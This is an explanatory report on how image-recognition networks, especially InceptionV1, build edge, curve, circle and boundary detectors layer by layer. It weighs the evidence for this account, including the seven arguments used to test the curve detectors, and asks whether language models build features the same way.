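# Layered features in image models, from edges to curves and circles, and whether language models build features the same way

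## The hypothesis and the concepts it needs

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a guess about what it shows. It works in layers, each processing the output of the one before. According to a long-standing hypothesis, the first layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into curves and corners, and still later layers combine curves into circles and shapes into parts of objects, such as wheels or a dog's snout. These detectors form as the network learns from labelled photographs, without anyone programming them by hand.

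Researchers have traced this construction most closely in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from text and have a different internal design. People often describe them in the same terms, with simple features of language in the early layers and abstract ideas in the later ones, but this description is much less settled for language models than for image models.

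### How an image network computes

A neuron in such a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant. A positive weight means that the input excites the neuron, and a negative weight means that the input inhibits it. Most image networks then apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights. As LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review for *Nature*, an algorithm works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error on labelled examples, adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many small sets of examples.

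A layer is a set of neurons that take their input from the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch of that input, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so the same detector is repeated across the image. Researchers usually count all the copies as one neuron.

A three-by-three filter might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. On a patch that is dark (0) in the left column and bright (1) elsewhere, the weighted sum is 3. On a patch of even brightness, the outer columns cancel and the sum is 0. An edge with the bright side on the left gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. A neuron with this filter therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right, and we can tell this from the nine weights alone. A neuron in the next layer could add this detector's output to that of a horizontal-edge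 detector at a neighbouring spot, with a constant of −4. Both edges together give 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, while either edge alone gives 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the second neuron is a crude corner detector. Real filters are messier, but this is the kind of construction this report is about.

The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the input that can affect it. The edge detector above has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A 3-by-3 filter in the second layer combines nine overlapping patches of that size, so its receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels, and a third-layer filter's is 7 by 7. Receptive fields grow with depth regardless of what the network learns, which will matter when judging the evidence.

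In *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use "feature" to mean a single number that depends on the input, typically a measure of how strongly some property is present. They hold that features correspond to directions. The activations of a layer with a hundred neurons are a hundred numbers, or a point in a hundred-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest direction is an individual neuron.

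The direction of a single neuron is not always the most useful one, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and cats produce the activations (2, 1) and cars (1, 2), so both neurons respond to both. Twice the first neuron minus the second gives 3 for cats and 0 for cars, while twice the second minus the first gives 0 for cats and 3 for cars. The layer therefore separates cats from cars, but along directions that don't match either neuron.

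A layer can hold more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Features that share neurons interfere slightly, but this does little harm as long as they rarely appear in the same image.

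Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that many visual concepts occupy a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, along which a property such as orientation varies continuously. On that view, a single direction captures only part of the concept. Most of the literature still defines a feature as a direction, which is good enough for most purposes.

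### Four claims in one

The hypothesis combines several claims that can be true or false separately. Olah and colleagues proposed three, which they called speculative. One is about features, one is about the connections between them, and one is about whether both recur across networks. Their essay also describes features as growing more complex with depth, but doesn't list this as a separate claim. It should be listed separately here because it is the claim that most needs checking in language models.

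The meaning claim is that a network's features correspond to properties a person can name. Good evidence comes from separate tests that could have disagreed. For a supposed curve detector, the photographs that activate it most should show curves, an image optimised from scratch to activate it should show a curve, and drawn curves should activate it while straight lines should not. A neuron whose strongest responses have nothing in common counts against the claim. Defenders can reply that the neuron was the wrong unit and that some other direction would match a single nameable property. That is often correct, but it makes the claim very hard to refute unless someone also supplies a method for finding the directions. A name can also be nearly right but still wrong. A detector of fur texture will respond to most dogs, so it could be mislabelled a dog detector. Olah and colleagues remark that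 the field lacks clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates with the object.

The order claim is that features become more complex or abstract from early layers to late ones. Testing it requires a measure of complexity that does not refer to the layer number. In a convolutional network, it also requires a baseline, because the wiring alone produces a trend from small patterns to large ones. A neuron that depends on 7 by 7 pixels cannot detect a dog's head, however it is trained. A rise in abstraction as well as size would be stronger evidence for the claim. An example is a late neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Abstract features in the first layers would count against the claim, and so would a rise that reverses before the output.

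The hypothesis also involves composition, which means that later features are computed from earlier ones through weights a person can understand. Every neuron in an image network is a function of the neurons before it, but composition is the stronger claim that this function makes sense once one knows what the inputs detect, as it did for the toy corner detector. A set of features together with the weights that connect them is a circuit. Olah and colleagues propose a demanding test for anyone who thinks they understand one, which is to predict what will change if they edit the weights. The claim fails where a feature depends on thousands of small weights that work jointly and mean nothing individually. Polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

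The last claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. Correlated neurons in two networks are weak evidence for this, since a fur detector in one and a dog-body detector in the other would correlate across any large set of photographs. A proper test would be to characterise the feature in each network separately and then check whether the same pattern of weights produces it. By 2020 Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four families of image network, and they called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". The claim has to be looser when comparing image and language models, because text contains no curves to detect and only the way features are built could carry over.

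Meaning, order, composition and universality are separate claims, and a network can satisfy some without the others. It would have meaning and order without composition if every layer held features with obvious names, from edges up to animals, but each feature drew faintly on everything in the layer below. It would have composition without order if its middle layers represented an idea in the abstract and its last layers turned that idea, through legible weights, into the exact letters of a word. Two networks could also share the same directions without anyone being able to say what the directions stood for, which would be universality without meaning. So a study that finds nameable features in a language model has settled only one of the four questions, whether the features have meaning.

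### Where the picture came from

The idea predates artificial neural networks that process images. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 single brain cells in anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They classed 233 as simple. A simple cell has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight boundaries between them, much like the three columns of weights in the filter above. It fires for a bar or an edge at one angle and in one place. For many of these cells, turning a bar of light by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells, which they called complex, also preferred a particular angle but responded to it across a wider region.

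To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme in which a complex cell receives signals from simple cells that share an orientation but have slightly staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the region sets off at least one of them. This was the first form of the composition claim. They did not trace the connections but inferred them from what the cells responded to, supported by the finding that cells with the same orientation sit together in columns. They called the scheme "tentative" and warned against taking it literally.

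Retellings of the 1962 paper rarely mention that the complex cell is in one sense less selective than the cells that supposedly feed it, because its response depends on orientation and much less on position. Hubel and Wiesel noticed this and thought it might be a first step towards recognising a form wherever it appears. So even in the founding example, going up a level can mean ignoring something, not only responding to something more elaborate. Any measure of "complexity" for the order claim has to account for that.

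Why edges, though? In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, gave an answer that involved no labels and no task. They wrote a patch of an image, $I(x,y)$, as a sum of basic patterns $\phi_i$, each with a strength $a_i$, and had an algorithm search for the patterns that made the following cost as small as possible:

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

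The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the patch. In the second, $S$ is a function that gives a smaller penalty when a patch is described with a few strong patterns than with many weak ones, $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparseness. The training patches were 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all of the 192 patterns had become small oriented stripes and edges, similar in form to the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal components analysis, a standard alternative that finds the directions of greatest variation in the data, does not give localised patterns of this kind.

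This result is the best reason to expect universality in the first layer of an image network. Edge filters are an efficient code for natural scenes, so quite different systems have reason to learn them. Olah and colleagues treat it as common knowledge that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns of this sort. But Olshausen and Field explained only one layer, and left the complex cells and all later stages as an open problem. Their argument also rests on the statistics of photographs, which text does not share. Fel and colleagues trace the sparse autoencoder, now a common tool for finding features in networks of every kind, to Olshausen and Field's method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

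Researchers needed a way to visualize the features in later layers before they could study them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. To inspect a feature, they took one of its strong activations, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, down to the pixels. This produced a picture of the structure in the photograph that had caused the activation. They found corners and combinations of edges with colours in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards, in the fifth.

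These results appear to match the hypothesis, and the study probably did more than any other to popularize it. Its support for the claims about meaning and order is limited because the published images cover only a random subset of features and the nine strongest responses of each. It provides almost no evidence about composition, because a gallery for each layer does not show which second-layer features contribute to a fourth-layer dog face. The study also gives some reason for caution in naming features. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that the feature was responding to the grass in the background.

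Two years later the account was standard. In the review by LeCun and colleagues, the first layer detects edges, the second detects motifs, which are particular arrangements of edges, the third combines motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. The wording is more tentative for the higher layers. The first two layers "typically" do this, the third "may", and the rest "would". In 2020, the introduction to the online journal Distill's series on circuits called this the "original narrative of deep learning" and acknowledged that some had come to doubt it. Some of the doubters held that image networks rely mostly on texture and local structure and hardly assemble shapes at all. The series proposed to settle the matter by examining the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 one at a time.

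### From pictures to text

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns to predict missing tokens, usually the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which move information differently from convolutional networks.

The model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. Attention carries information between positions. For each token, it scores how relevant the other tokens are and blends information from them in proportion to the scores, so the text determines which words influence which. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, gives the example of a translation system that, while producing a word, can draw on the corresponding words of the source sentence wherever they appear.

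An MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of layers of neurons that compute weighted sums, with a function like ReLU between the layers. In a transformer, it processes each token position separately. A standard transformer layer contains one attention block and one MLP block.

Each of the two blocks computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between cancels it.

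People readily apply the layered picture to language models. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that an understanding of the hierarchical nature of features transfers from vision to language, and that people who discuss language models often borrow the vocabulary of vision, with "metaphorical edge-detectors/syntax-detectors" that feed higher-level concepts. The commenter made the remark in passing, in an argument over whether publishing such research speeds up AI development, and offered no experiment to support it. It is believable as an account of how people talk, but it is very little evidence about language models. Bengio and colleagues, who are more eminent, also state the general principle. They say they believe that deep networks excel because features in one layer combine in many ways into more abstract features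 in the next. Their claim covers all deep networks, but the support they give right after it concerns perception.

This account may not transfer so easily to language models. A single pixel means nothing alone, so an image network has to build up from brightness to anything a person could name, whereas a token is often a whole word that already carries much of its meaning. Receptive fields grow with depth in an image network, which guarantees some of the order in its features, but attention can reach a distant word in the very first layer. The residual stream also keeps early results available to every later layer, so a feature in layer 20 need not depend on features in layer 19. Finally, a language model has to produce a particular token, so its last layers may have to convert the abstractions formed in the middle layers back into something concrete.

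## How InceptionV1 builds curves and circles from edges

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. It set a record at that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

Researchers call the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons, early vision. These layers are a good place to test the composition claim because every chain of connections back to the pixels is short.

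| Layer | Neurons | Largest filter | Largest receptive field, in pixels | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 | edges, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1 × 1 | 11 × 11 | edges with either side dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3 × 3 | 19 × 19 | lines, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | 5 × 5 | 59 × 59 | early curves, small circles |
| mixed3b | 480 | 5 × 5 | 91 × 91 | full curves, circles, spirals, boundaries |

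Receptive fields grow this quickly because of two pooling steps, one after conv2d0 and one after conv2d2. Each keeps only the strongest activation in every 3-by-3 neighbourhood and halves the width and height of the grid. The first pooling step is why the receptive field grows even at conv2d1, where each filter covers a single position.

The last two layers in the table are Inception modules, which gave the network its name. An Inception module applies filters of three sizes and a pooling step to the same input in parallel, then joins the results. Wide filters need many weights when they take in every neuron of the previous layer, so a set of 1-by-1 filters, called a bottleneck, first condenses the input. In mixed3b, the bottleneck reduces 256 inputs to 32 before 96 filters of 5 by 5 process them. This takes about 85,000 weights instead of the roughly 614,000 that direct connections would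 need.

The bottleneck makes the weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues find how a neuron in mixed3a affects one in mixed3b by multiplying the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it. This ignores the ReLU between them, so the connections they describe approximate what the network computes.

### From pixels to lines

Each neuron in conv2d0 has 147 weights, one for each of the three colours at each of 49 pixels. Most of these neurons are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. These filters are messier than the first-layer filters of other image networks, probably because the training methods of 2014 adjusted the earliest layers poorly. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show cleaner first-layer filters from a later version of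 the same network and attribute the improvement to batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range during training.

Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. If one fires for an edge with the bright side on the right, its partner fires for an edge with the bright side on the left.

The neurons in conv2d1 combine these pairs of filters. The earlier vertical-edge filter gives 3 when the bright side is on the right and 0 when it is on the left, and its partner does the reverse. A neuron that adds the two gives 3 either way, so it detects the edge whichever side is dark. Researchers call these neurons complex Gabors, after the complex cells of Hubel and Wiesel. Lines perpendicular to the edge inhibit them. They also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position, partly because they combine several similar filters and partly because of the pooling step just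 before them.

Anyone can look up the weights in InceptionV1, but wiring of this kind is still hard to test in a brain. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used recordings from a mouse's visual cortex and an electron-microscope map of its synapses. They scored each neuron by how much the images that strongly excite it differ from one another, on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. On average, the score rose by 0.16 from a neuron to the neurons it sends signals to, compared with 0.14 for nearby pairs without a synapse. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, but the gap between connected and unconnected pairs is small, and the data cover only 19 sending neurons.

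In conv2d2, the network starts to combine edges into simple shapes. About a quarter of the layer's neurons detect lines, responding more strongly to a single longer line than to the striped pattern of a Gabor filter. Others detect tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one detects a tiny circle. Many of the rest respond to textures and colours.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of curve neuron in this layer. One responds to several nested arcs with the same orientation, and the other to "combed edges", in which short lines stick out at right angles from a longer one. Both are imprecise and respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, which the researchers call an echo. The shape detectors in this layer also generally fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shape.

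### From lines to shapes and boundaries

The features become much more varied in mixed3a. The curve detectors there resemble the full ones in later layers but still have echoes. Small-circle detectors combine the tiny curves and the tiny circle from conv2d2, and some also detect eyes. Triangle detectors combine lines, although later layers seem to use them mostly as general detectors of several edges at once.

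A few neurons in mixed3a detect the absence of colour. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any strong colour switches them off. Their construction is as easy to follow as a shape detector's, but it excludes colours instead of assembling parts. Colour detectors in earlier layers compare one hue with its opposite, while many from mixed3a onward compare a hue with grey.

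The full curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels and have no echoes. A whole circle of that radius would be about 120 pixels wide, but each neuron responds to an area only 91 pixels wide, so each detector covers only an arc. Other neurons in this layer respond to circles, spirals, S-shapes and divots (small, sharp curves that stick out).

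Mixed3b also contains boundary detectors, which combine several signs that one object has ended and another has begun, including edges, changes in colour or fineness of texture, and the ends of lines. In photographs they can look like another set of edge detectors. Most respond to a change in either direction. A few neurons in the same layer already detect very small heads, or fur that parts like hair on a person's head.

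The layers don't separate simple features from complex ones cleanly. Plain colour detectors are still common in mixed3b, next to the head detectors. Many other neurons there have no good name because they seem to be on the way to detecting some part of an animal but also respond to much else. The researchers who catalogued early vision sorted its neurons into families and suspected that some of the families were real, but regarded many as categories of convenience. They studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 80% of early vision, but only about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in the whole network.

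The next layer, mixed4a, is the first with detectors for three-dimensional geometry, and the distinction between shapes and objects starts to blur there. Cammarata and colleagues think neuron 406 is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions than as a detector of upward-facing curves, though they acknowledge that this is a judgement call. Its response to drawn curves suggests the simpler description, apart from a puzzling extra response at two other angles, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant. This example calls for caution about the meaning claim, because a neuron's response to drawn curves may suggest a name that is accurate but too abstract.

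### The curve circuit

The full curve detectors receive most of their input from the simpler curve and line detectors in mixed3a. Each connection is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, with one weight for each position where the earlier detector can fire. Olah and colleagues plotted the grid between an early curve detector and a full one with the same orientation. The large positive weights formed an arc in the shape of the curve, and the weights around the arc were zero or slightly negative.

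This arrangement makes sense because each short stretch of a long curve is a line or a gentler curve that runs in the local direction, so early detectors firing at the right places along the arc are evidence for the whole curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they count against it. An early detector whose orientation is close to the full curve's, but not identical, has larger positive weights on the side of the arc that it matches better.

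Suppose, as an invented example, that an arch detector takes input from three positions. It should fire for a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right. Each match adds 1. A line with the opposite slope, such as a falling line on the left, subtracts 1, and any other line adds 0. The detector also adds a constant, called the bias, of −1.5.

| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | Total with bias | After ReLU |
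|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flat line | 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Arch without its right end | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross-hatching with all three slopes everywhere | 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The incomplete arch produces a weak response, much as incomplete shapes do in the real network. The cross-hatching shows why the negative weights are useful. It has a rising line on the left, a flat one in the middle and a falling one on the right, so without inhibition it would score 1.5, the same as a true arch. With inhibition, the falling line on the left cancels the rising one, and the rising line on the right cancels the falling one. Cammarata and colleagues make a similar point about the real detectors, which must distinguish a single curve from a repeating texture.

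InceptionV1 builds line detectors and early curve detectors the same way, one step earlier. Edge detectors excite them when the edges they detect lie along the line or curve. From pixels to full curves, the network therefore repeats one operation, detecting a simpler version of the shape at each point along its outline.

The weights form a recognisable picture of the shape, which is strong evidence for the composition claim, but the account is incomplete. Many smaller weights also feed the curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues do not know what these weights do. They found nothing in the weights to suggest a second, unrelated cause of firing. The detectors also respond slightly more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, and nobody has fully explained why. This preference may reflect real objects, such as wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks around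 the rim. Cammarata and colleagues also suggest that it may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector.

### From curves to circles

A circle contains curves of every orientation, each in a particular place. It has an arch at the top, an upside-down arch at the bottom, and sideways curves on the left and right. A circle detector has positive weights from each curve detector at the position where that curve would appear in the circle.

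To extend the invented example to circles, suppose four curve detectors, one for each side of a circle, each output 1.5 when their curve is present. A circle detector that adds these outputs with a bias of −4 gives 6 − 4 = 2 for a full circle and 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 if one side is missing. For half a circle the total is 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If each curve moves to the opposite side of the centre, so that all four face away from it, the same inputs produce a detector for a different shape, which the researchers call an evolute. InceptionV1 also has evolute detectors.

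The circle detector loses some of the information in its inputs. Each curve detector's response depends on orientation, but a circle looks the same when rotated, so the combined response hardly depends on orientation. Complex Gabors similarly discard information about which side of an edge is dark.

The first curve detectors and the first circle detector in InceptionV1 appear in the same layer, conv2d2, although edges, curves and circles are often described as three successive levels. The tiny circle detector takes its input directly from early edge detectors. It has positive weights for edges at right angles to the line from the centre, like those along a circle's outline. A neighbouring neuron has positive weights for edges along that line and detects diverging lines.

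Tiny curves from conv2d2 form small circles in mixed3a, and the full curves of mixed3b form large circles in a later layer, mixed4a. In the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues found the same general pattern of weights at both sizes. Much of the progress from layer to layer in early vision is therefore an increase in scale, which growing receptive fields make possible. This makes circles weaker evidence for the order claim. Boundary detectors are better evidence because they respond to the end of an object, which several quite different patterns can indicate.

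### High-low frequency detectors

A feature that nobody predicted makes a better test than curve detectors. Anyone might guess that an image network needs curve detectors, and researchers who expect to find curves could see them too readily in a plot of weights.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons of this kind in mixed3a. They fire when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail (high frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low frequency). In photographs this often happens where an object in sharp focus, such as a hummingbird's head, meets a blurred background. It can also happen within a single object, as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

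The strongest inputs to all fifteen detectors come from the same two groups of neurons in conv2d2, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. A detector with fine detail on its left has positive weights from the fine group on the left and negative weights from it on the right. The weights from the coarse group are reversed.

To check that the two groups were real, the researchers applied non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that breaks a large table of numbers into a few patterns that add up to it. It recovered one fine pattern and one coarse pattern. They then generated images of waves at different frequencies and angles, and found that each pattern's response depended largely on frequency rather than angle. The same two components appeared in other networks without InceptionV1's bottleneck, which forces the inputs through a small number of channels and could have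 made the split look neater than it is.

In mixed3b, these neurons mainly help detect boundaries. Of the 20 neurons there with the strongest connections to them, eight detect some kind of boundary. A detector of vertical boundaries takes positive input both from neurons that respond to fine detail on the left and from neurons that respond to it on the right, so it responds to a change in detail regardless of which side is finer.

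The researchers found similar detectors in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also traced the fine and coarse components in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and another relative of InceptionV1. The detectors match in their wiring as well as their responses, which is good support for universality. But the sample is small, and the networks are all related convolutional networks, most of them trained on the same collection of photographs.

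By 2020, neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be discovered in artificial networks before they were found in brains. Olah and colleagues wrote that a successful prediction of this kind would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. In 2026, Ding and colleagues reported something close to this in the mouse visual cortex. Many of the neurons they studied had a receptive field with two parts, one that responded to a texture even when it shifted and another that required a fixed pattern. In 77% of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the part that tolerated shifts preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues say this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors.

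To get these results, they trained a small image network to predict how each mouse's neurons would respond, then used it to design images that should excite a given neuron. The next day they showed such images to the same mouse, and the neurons responded strongly. However, they ran most of the tests involving frequency only on the small network. The study also did not examine whether the mouse neurons combine separate fine and coarse inputs, as the ones in InceptionV1 do, so it supports universality for the feature but not yet for the circuit.

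### One recipe at many angles

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors share one design. Their inputs are the same, and only the angle at which the weights divide the receptive field changes. The ten curve detectors are also rotated versions of each other. Researchers call this property rotational equivariance. In mathematical terms, a function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

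Here $x$ is an image and $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations that the curve detectors produce at one position. On the left, $g$ rotates the image around that position, and on the right it reorders the list. If the ten detectors were evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36 degrees would produce the same ten numbers, each moved one place along the list.

The weights have the same symmetry. When Olah and colleagues compared curve detectors that were 90 degrees apart, each took its positive input from the early curve detector with its own orientation and its negative input from the one with the opposite orientation, and the arc of weights was also rotated by 90 degrees. Understanding the connections of one curve detector is therefore enough to work out those of the others. Because the earlier lines and curves also come in rotated copies, this symmetry reduces the amount to understand in the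 circuit by a factor of about 50.

Other transformations produce families too. Some neurons detect the same pattern in different hues, and circle detectors recur at different sizes. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs more common, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right. This is likely because photographs show dogs facing either way but seldom upside down.

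Researchers could be partly imagining the symmetry, so Olah and colleagues tested it with a prediction. They trained a network roughly like InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way regardless of rotation. If the families in the original network were real, similar ones should appear in the new one. The new network did learn similar families, of detectors for curves, boundaries, divots and parting fur. It was very inaccurate at classifying photographs because the researchers didn't try to tune it, but the prediction concerned only its features.

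The natural symmetry is approximate. Some families lack a member, and some members have slightly different wiring. Olah and colleagues chose their four curve detectors for clean weights and even spacing, but the full set of ten leaves two large gaps in the angles it covers. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that fill gaps.

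### A circuit written by hand

Someone who understands how a network detects curves should be able to build a curve detector without copying the network's weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes such a detector. One of the researchers wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, without any training, so that Gabor filters form simple lines, simple lines form better lines and early curves, and those form full curves. The program made hundreds of neurons by setting around 50,000 parameters across five layers, compared with roughly 650,000 in the first five layers of InceptionV1.

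The researchers then drew curves with many different radii and orientations and compared the two sets of detectors. The hand-written neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did. This is the best evidence for the composition claim in early vision, because the hand-written detectors would not have worked if the recipe had left out an essential step. A plot of weights is weaker evidence because it can seem meaningful after the fact.

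The test shows that the recipe is enough to detect drawn curves, but the hand-written detectors handle variations in colour and texture less well than the natural ones. The natural detectors respond to a curve largely regardless of its colour, brightness or texture. Some of that tolerance presumably comes from the colour and texture neurons that feed into the shape detectors at each layer, and from the many small weights that the recipe leaves out.

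## How the curve detectors were tested, and what later methods found

The hand-written circuit is one of Olah and colleagues' seven arguments that the ten neurons in mixed3b really detect curves. Most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons for ears or faces. Curve detectors fall between the two, and anyone can draw a curve to test one.

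### The seven arguments

| Argument | What the researchers did and found | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimised an image from scratch to activate the neuron, and got a curve | Meaning |
| Dataset examples | Collected the photographs that activate the neuron most, and found curves at the expected angle | Meaning |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves, lines and corners, and got strong responses only to curves near one orientation | Meaning |
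| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs, and saw one detector take over as another stopped firing | Meaning |
| Implementation | Traced the weights into the neuron, and found a procedure for detecting curves | Composition |
| Use | Traced the weights out of the neuron, and found detectors of circles, spirals and other curved shapes | Composition, and indirectly meaning |
| Hand-written circuit | Set the weights of an empty network by hand, and got similar responses | Composition |

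All seven concern one layer of one network, so they provide no evidence for universality and little for order.

The arguments about what the neurons detect make up for each other's weaknesses. Photographs show how a neuron behaves on the kind of image the network learned from, but a photograph of a curve always contains other things too. An optimised image contains only details that raised the neuron's activation, so a curve in it is evidence that curves themselves cause the neuron to fire. Drawings let researchers change one property at a time.

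It is harder to show that a neuron responds only to curves than to show that it responds to them at all. Olah and colleagues accept that their arguments don't rule out other kinds of images also activating the curve detectors. They conclude only that any such images must be rare or activate the neurons more weakly.

### One neuron in detail

The researchers studied 3b:379, neuron 379 in layer mixed3b, most closely. It fires in 11% of cases across the ImageNet photographs. Its value before ReLU averages about −200, and stronger activations are rarer.

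The strongest activations come from curves that resemble the neuron's optimised image. Weak activations come from curves that are too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Totals near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative totals come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, so someone who looked only at those photographs might call it a clock detector. To find out which parts of each image activated the neuron, the researchers multiplied each activation in mixed3a by its weight into 3b:379. These products add up to the neuron's total if one ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck. The large contributions came from the curves in the images.

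One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves with an opposing orientation and unrelated images, without seeing the neuron's activations. The sample included equal numbers of images from each range of activation strength, because a random sample would have contained hardly any strong activations. The labels corresponded well to the activations, and when the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a curve.

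Some images activated 3b:379 although the labeller had seen no curve in them. A visualization of the contributions from mixed3a showed that many of these images contained a faint curve. The labeller had been looking at curves for so long that he was seeing afterimages and no longer trusted his eyes. The researchers suggested that the neuron spots such curves better than a person does. They may be right, but they judged the neuron correct in these cases after the labelling was done, with the help of a visualization.

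A harder problem is that strong activations are extremely rare. When the researchers weighted the sample by how often each level of activation occurs, most of the curves seemed to be in images that activated the neuron weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, since even a small error rate produces many errors across so many images, so they did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

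The researchers measured how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average output, or expected activation. An activation of 50 that occurs in 1% of cases adds 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the average, the same as an activation of 5 in 10% of cases. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379. The other 45% comes from images in which a person did not see the right kind of curve. The researchers consider the measure conservative and attribute this remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Even so, the evidence that the neuron detects only curves is much better for strong activations than for weak ones.

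Drawn curves gave clearer results. The best drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the photographs. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference. Tight curves activated the neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones. This makes sense because a tighter curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them.

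Neuron 3b:379 responds to curves of very different radii, so it might be responding to any shape that points the right way. To check this, the researchers drew sharp angles and rounded them in steps. An angle produced some response when one of its two lines ran along the neuron's preferred curve, and the maximum response grew with each step towards a smooth arc. Straight edges also produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations.

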